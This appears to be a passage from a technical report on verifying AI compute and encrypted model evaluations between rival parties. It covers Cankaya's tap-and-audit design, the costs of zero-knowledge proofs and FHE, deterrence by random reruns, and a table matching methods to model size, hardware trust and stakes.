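The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a related design in 2026 for agreements between rival states. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording everything and auditing random samples later. Simple devices called taps capture the traffic on a data center's network cables. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the records, and the data center's owner keeps the readable copies.

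When the verifier names a sample, the owner loads those records onto air-gapped computers, which have no connection to the outside. The computers rerun the work and release only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. Each side supplies some of the machines, and the machines check one another's results, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Guards, sensors and inspections protect the site. Cankaya prefers this to TEEs because rival states are unlikely to trust commercial hardware vendors.

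Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup plan if they become practical. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as plain inference, so proving 1% of requests would add 72% to the computation, and proving one in a thousand would add about 7%. Rerunning those same one in a thousand requests instead of proving them adds only 0.1%, though the sealed site and its guards cost extra.

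An encrypted test could use the same kind of site without the network taps, because the evaluator already has the ciphertexts it sent and received. The sealed machines would only have to load the committed weights, rerun the sampled questions and report whether the results match. If the evaluator also trusts the site to keep the questions secret, the two sides can skip FHE and run the whole test there at normal speed.

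Cankaya also explains why a small sample may be enough. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if the verifier catches it even once, and it has no reason to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If an owner would lose five times as much from exposure as it would gain from a false score, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. If the owner has to falsify a tenth of the answers, rerunning three at random gives a 27% chance of detection.

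But a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a software bug can also change a hash. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treats every error as a violation, while a cheater could dismiss real violations as errors. The parties therefore need to test the system beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. For an encrypted run, they could start by repeating the computation on a second machine. If the two reruns agree with each other but not with the owner's answer, a fault in the rerun probably didn't cause the mismatch.

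### Choosing a method

Model size matters most because it determines whether encryption is affordable. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 50 times as long as Llama-3-8B, or 1,300 GPU-hours for 1,000 short questions. A mixture-of-experts model normally saves time by running only some of its experts for each token, but encryption would hide which ones a token needs, so the server would have to run them all. Running a model this large might still be affordable for a one-token test, but nobody has demonstrated it, and Belfort's next two models will have only 27 and 70 billion parameters.

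Attested hardware adds little overhead by comparison. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured just under 1% extra latency for a 32-billion-parameter model running in an H100's protected mode, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. That test used ordinary inference, and encrypted inference could slow down more because it moves much more data.

In the table, hardware is "trusted" if an independent host or a joint seal protects it from the owner. The stakes are high if the owner would risk a great deal for a false result.

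| Model | Hardware | Stakes | Suggested method | Computing time for 1,000 short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without bootstrapping | Trusted | Any | FHE with attestation | About half an hour on one thread, run one at a time |
| Small network without bootstrapping | Owner's alone | Any | FHE with one ciphertext proof for the whole batch | At least 80 minutes with the 2025 prover |
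| Language model up to 8 billion parameters | Trusted | Low | FHE with attestation | About 26 GPU-hours |
| Language model up to 8 billion parameters | Trusted | High | FHE with attestation, plus 30 to 60 random reruns on sealed machines | About 27 to 28 GPU-hours |
| Language model up to 8 billion parameters | Owner's alone | Low | FHE with attestation, plus 30 random reruns by an inspector | About 27 GPU-hours |
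| Language model up to 8 billion parameters | Owner's alone | High | **No adequate method yet**; agree on a sealed site first | Not applicable |
| Frontier model | Trusted | Any | An ordinary test in an enclave or at a sealed site, without FHE | Close to ordinary inference |
| Frontier model | Owner's alone | Any | **No adequate method yet**; agree on a sealed site first | Not applicable |
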